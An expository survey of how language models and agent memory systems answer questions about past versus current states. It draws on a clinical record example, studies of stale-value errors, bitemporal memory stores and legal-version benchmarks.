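In March, a receptionist at a clinic registers a new patient with a penicillin allergy and an address in Leeds. In May, a doctor learns that the patient was never allergic to penicillin and changes the entry to "no known allergies". In June, the patient moves to York and the receptionist updates the address. In July, someone asks about 15 April.

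| Question | Allergy | Address |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the record on 15 April? | penicillin | Leeds |
| What was true on 15 April? | no known allergies | Leeds |
| What is in the record now? | no known allergies | York |

"What was the allergy before the change?" could mean what the record said or what was actually true of the patient. These have different answers after the correction, but the same answer after the move. A reviewer who wants to know why a doctor avoided penicillin in April needs to know what the record said, while a doctor taking the patient's medical history needs to know what was true.

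### Two dates for every entry

Database designers deal with this by giving each fact two kinds of time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines valid time as the period in which a fact was true, and transaction time as the period in which the store contained it. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, calls the moment when the system received the fact "recording time". Each entry needs four dates, a start and an end for both valid time and transaction time. Suppose the patient moved on 1 June and the receptionist found out and updated the record a week later. The new address's valid time starts on 1 June, and its transaction time starts on 8 June.

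| Value | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded at | Superseded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 3 March | | 3 March | 12 May |
| No known allergies | 3 March | | 12 May | |
| Leeds | 3 March | | 3 March | 8 June |
| Leeds | 3 March | 1 June | 8 June | |
| York | 1 June | | 8 June | |

Leeds appears twice because the receptionist learned only on 8 June when that address had stopped being correct. To ask about the world at time *w*, using what the record contained at time *r*, we look for the value that satisfies

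valid from ≤ *w* < valid to, and recorded at ≤ *r* < superseded at,

where a blank end date means that the period is still open. The two questions about April are then two settings of the same query:

1. For what was in the record in April, *w* and *r* are both 15 April. The allergy is penicillin.
2. For what was true in April, *w* is 15 April and *r* is today. The result is no known allergies.

Both settings return Leeds for the address, but they give different answers for 4 June, when the record still listed Leeds and the patient already lived in York. So a real change can also lead to different answers, but only for dates between the change and its entry in the record.

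*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains that a system that keeps a single time for each fact can't tell a change in the world from a later correction. In an example from *TOKI* (2026), Alice's record lists penicillin as her medication from March, and on 15 April someone adds amoxicillin. If Alice switched drugs, the penicillin entry's valid period should end on the day she switched. If she never took penicillin, that entry should have no valid period. The two values alone don't show which happened. *LEDGER* defines both kinds of time but uses a simplified setting in which they are the same.

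Entries that take effect later than they appear may also be hard for language models. Guo and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 long logs of items moving between 16 slots. In one version, some moves took effect only if a later line confirmed them. Opus answered correctly about the final state in 12 of 17 of these logs, compared with 16 of 17 when every move took effect immediately. The difference is only four logs, and none of the questions was about an earlier state.

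### Mistaken entries and outdated ones

The mistaken allergy entry resembles a false belief in the deceptive-box task. The patient never had the allergy, just as the tube never held Smarties, so the entry doesn't match any past state of the world. The old address is more like the outdated photograph, because it is still correct about when the receptionist entered it. It becomes like Maxi's belief only if someone relies on it after the move, for instance by posting a letter to Leeds in July.

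Wimmer and Hartl thought young children misunderstood questions about belief. A model might similarly misunderstand questions about records, treating "What was in the record in April?" as a question about what was true in April. It would get the address right, because the recorded address was correct in April and changed later. It would get the allergy wrong, because that entry was incorrect in April and was corrected later. A model that always gave the latest value would get both wrong, so asking about both fields could distinguish these explanations.

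The correct answer about the patient's allergy in April is also the latest value, so a model with a strong bias toward the latest state would look accurate. A model that mistook the correction for a change would answer "penicillin", reporting a past allergy the patient never had.

Most of the tests described below involve real changes, and none of them focuses on clinical records.

### When the old value is always wrong

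Two papers from September 2026 examine what happens to old values after an update, but both use only questions about the current state. Guo and colleagues wrote 180 ledgers, or sequences of updates to things like a meeting room or a delivery pickup point. Some updates replaced a single value, while others replaced part or all of a record with several fields. Each ledger became four dialogues. The wording came from either fixed templates or a language model, and one mention of an old value, described as obsolete, came either 24 or 4 messages before the question. Three models answered all 720 prompts, giving 2,160 responses.

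On the dialogues with generated wording, moving the obsolete mention closer raised Qwen2.5-7B's old-value answers from 39 to 50 out of 180, or by 6.1 percentage points. The whole increase came from records with several fields, where such answers rose from 25 to 39. For single values, they fell from 14 to 11. Llama-3.1-8B's old-value answers fell from seven to five, and GPT-4o made no errors.

The wording of the mention had a larger effect. In another set of 600 dialogues, the user remarked shortly before the question that they were "still thinking about" an old preference. Qwen gave an old value in 84.8% of these dialogues and GPT-4o in 19%. When Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to say that the preference was an earlier choice and no longer current, the figures fell to 25.5% and zero. The original remark could suggest that the user had gone back to the old preference, so some of the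 answers counted as errors may have been reasonable interpretations.

*Lost with a Map* measures how much influence a replaced value still has. Its researchers constructed 214 pairs of dialogues for each of eight models. Both dialogues in a pair contain the same first value in the same position, and only a cue at the end determines whether that value still holds or a second one has replaced it. The researchers then masked the first value, so that the model couldn't draw on that part of the text when answering, and measured the change in

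log P(first value) − log P(second value).

Masking the old mention lowered the log odds of the old value over the new one by an average of 14.66 when the old value was current and by 6.31 when it was superseded. A drop of 6.31 cuts the odds by a factor of about 550. Some drop is expected whenever the only mention of a value disappears, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative. An update weakens a model's reliance on the old mention without ending it. Four turns after an update, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

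Both papers suggest that the information needed to answer a question about a past state is usually still available to the model. They can't show whether the model would use it when asked, because the old value is always the wrong answer in both papers. The same influence that causes a stale-value error could help with a question about the past. If Guo and colleagues had asked which meeting room the user had before the last change, moving a mention of that room closer to the question might have improved accuracy. Their ledgers already contain the previous values, so this test would be easy to add.

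The researchers' proposed remedy also depends on the question being about the present. A program finds the current and old values in the dialogue, and the researchers then shift the model's attention toward the current one. In five models, this raised accuracy by 45 to 79 points. If the question were about an earlier state, the method would still favor the current value unless the program also worked out which time the question was about.

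Conversational-memory benchmarks often have the same limitation. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests chat assistants on five abilities, including keeping up with changed information. *MoM* (2026) counts 78 questions of this kind among the benchmark's 500. A comparison of benchmarks in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that these questions require the later value. A model that always gave the latest state would therefore do well on them. The grading instructions, reproduced in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), also accept an answer that includes earlier information as long as it gives the updated answer. If past-state questions had an equally lenient rule, "Leeds, and later York" would count as a correct answer to where the patient used to live.

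### Where did the user live before the move?

In *TEM*, Song, Zhuang and Shi (2026) asked directly about previous values. They wrote 600 chat sessions involving 60 invented people whose homes, jobs and favorite drinks change. Of the 420 questions, 180 are about the current state and 240 are about earlier states, including 60 about where someone lived immediately before their latest move.

A language model extracted facts from each session, and the researchers compared ways of storing and presenting them. An overwriting memory kept only the latest value of each fact. A second memory kept every value in the order it was received, and a third added the label "[historical]" to each replaced value. The researchers also tested the models on the full conversations. The table gives the share of correct answers to the 60 questions about the previous home.

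| What the model received | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value only | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| All values in order, no labels | 42% | 65% | 82% | 77% |
| All values in order, with labels | 98% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Full conversations | 58% | 97% | 73% | 92% |

If the memory overwrites old entries, it is almost impossible for the model to answer where the patient lived before the move. Replying "York", the current address, is a latest-state error, but it is not evidence of the model's own bias, because York is the only address the model received. The best response would be to say that the earlier address is unknown.

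Overall scores can hide this. Answering only the 180 current-state questions correctly would score 43%, and the overwriting memory scored between 30% and 43% overall. With Llama, overwriting scored higher than keeping every value without labels, which scored 20%. Llama gave 83 correct answers with the unlabelled history, 25 of them about the previous home, so it answered at most 58 of the 180 current-state questions (32%) correctly. Keeping old values made past-state questions answerable, but it also exposed the model to proactive interference.

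Labels removed most of the difficulty on both kinds of question. They help with the 60 questions about the previous home because the right answer is always the last labeled address. A question like "Where did the user live before moving to Chengdu?" can also require the model to use the order of the addresses, because several earlier ones may have the same label. Labels also raised accuracy on the other 360 questions by 17 to 56 points, though these include the questions about the present.

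The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if it included the right place name, even alongside others. Song and colleagues give examples in which models used an old value as the current one or confused the values before and after an update, but they don't count how many wrong answers named the latest home. On LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations with questions on many subjects, adding labels changed the scores by less than 0.3 points. Labels evidently help when a question requires choosing between versions, which LoCoMo's questions may rarely do.

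Another drawback is that the label depends only on the order in which the memory received the values, and Song and colleagues note that this order doesn't establish when an event took effect. In the patient record, the mistaken allergy and the old address would both become "[historical]", making a model more likely to infer that the patient used to be allergic to penicillin. A label such as "entered in error" would prevent this, but only if the system could recognize a correction.

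Ordering by arrival time also causes errors when a system rereads an old document. If it rereads an April form in July, Leeds will look like the newest address. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) treats such rereads separately from reverts, in which a value actually returns to what it was.

### What memory systems keep

Memory systems differ in what they do with old values. When a value changes, the store described in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) closes the old version's transaction time and adds a new version. When a user deletes a value, the store closes both its valid time and its transaction time but keeps the version. *LEDGER* also keeps replaced values for questions about earlier dates, but deleting a value removes it from answers about both the past and the present. A patient might want this for sensitive information, so failing to answer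 a question about a past state isn't always a fault.

A system can also lose an earlier value without erasing it from storage. On *LongMemEval*'s questions about changed information, *MoM* compares the retrieved messages in pairs and drops the earlier one if the two give different values for the same thing. This helps with questions about the present, but it would remove the right answer to a question about the past. *CALM* avoids this problem by selecting records to suit the question.

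*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) compared six memory systems on 56 short sequences of sessions. In some sequences, a reliable source updated a fact. In others, an unreliable source contradicted it, and the system was supposed to keep the original. Gemini-3-Flash then used what each system had stored to answer questions, including ones about the current value, the previous value and where a value came from.

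Two of the systems, Graphiti and LangMem, had similar overall scores of 62.5% and 65.2%. Graphiti scored 96.4% on previous values and 66.1% on current ones, while LangMem scored 67.9% and 80.4%. The percentages for previous values are consistent with 28 questions, which would make the gap about eight answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 48 percentage points. Still, the overall scores alone would have hidden a large difference in what the two systems kept. Ding and Wu call the loss of a previous value "historical overwrite".

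Gemini answered every previous-value question correctly when it received the complete sessions instead of a system's stored memory. A recent model can answer these questions, at least in short texts with few updates, and the errors with LangMem came from what the memory had kept or retrieved. Adding session order and dates to an ordinary search over the sessions raised accuracy on previous values from 75% to 86%, but overall accuracy rose only from 68.3% to 68.8%. Dates can't help if the search misses the relevant session.

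Questions about who had supplied a value, or whether it was in dispute, were harder. A reader would need this information to tell a correction from a change. Gemini answered 66% of these questions correctly with the complete sessions, and 18% with Mem0, the weakest memory system. Ding and Wu inspected the errors by hand and found that 20 of Mem0's 27 errors occurred because the stored memory no longer contained the source.

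### The law on the day

Laws are public records with dated amendments, and courts often need an earlier version. Some tests specify the time or version. In one *LexKairos* (2026) task, the model is given a statute's name and a date and must identify the version then in force. *VersionRAG* (2025) includes 20 questions about specific versions in software manuals, such as the stability level of a function in Node.js 20.19.0. In legal practice, the reader usually has to notice from the facts that an earlier version applies.

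*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses questions of this kind about German law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful then, but an amendment that August allowed it. A language model wrote the questions, and legal experts checked them and accepted 197 that required an earlier version of the law. A second model graded the answers. For the 113 questions about a single provision, the table gives the share of answers with the right outcome, then the share that applied the right version of the law.

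| Model | No legal text supplied | Web search | Only text in force on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% / 35% | 47% / 45% | 73% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% / 15% | 64% / 63% | 81% / 68% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% / 12% | 40% / 15% | 44% / 47% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model could reach the right outcome by guessing. The first column also includes refusals, because the prompt told models to say when they lacked information, and Opus did so 25 times. For the last column, a program extracted the date from the question and removed every version that wasn't in force on that date, so the model did not have to choose between versions, as with Textual Time Travel's snapshots.

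The results don't show that models generally default to the latest law. Prior and colleagues compared questions about events before and after October 2014 and found that models did significantly better on the later ones only with web search, which may return current law more readily. On a separate set of questions about amendments made after the models' training, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version in 14% of answers when it had no legal text. The models tended to apply the old rules on these questions. They may default to whichever version they learned best.

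A model can also reach the right outcome from the wrong version of a text, because many amendments don't affect the result. *NitiBench+* (2026) gave models questions from Thai court decisions with either the current law or the text in force at the time. The older text brought their outcomes closer to the courts' by only 1.6 points where the law had been amended and 4.5 points where it had been repealed. It improved the quality of their reasoning more.

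In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that models favor newer law. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. In half of them, the court applied the older law, usually because the events had happened before the change. The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these cases and asked which provisions applied. The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court named, in the same version, divided by the number that either named. All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did.

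The two-location problem arises again because there are only two versions of the law. But the samples contained equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, so a model that confused the versions at random would wrongly apply the new law about as often as the old. Instead, using the new law in place of the old accounted for 69% to 94% of the errors, weighted by the number of provisions in each case, and the reverse accounted for at most 14%.

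This resembles a latest-state error, but the prompts didn't describe the change in the law or supply the text of either version, so the models had to rely on their training. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause, because on separate questions the models identified which statute a provision came from with 88% to 100% accuracy, and all of them scored above 80% on the rules about when each law applies.

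Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from about 0.14 to between 0.47 and 0.50 when the prompt included a short reminder to consider when events happened and whether the new law was retroactive. The reminder didn't specify which version to use. Claude Opus 4.6 improved less, from below 0.03 to between 0.10 and 0.13. Huang and colleagues suggest that models settle on the newer law too readily unless something prompts them to consider the alternative. The original prompt gives no such cue, and neither does the question "Where will Sally look?"
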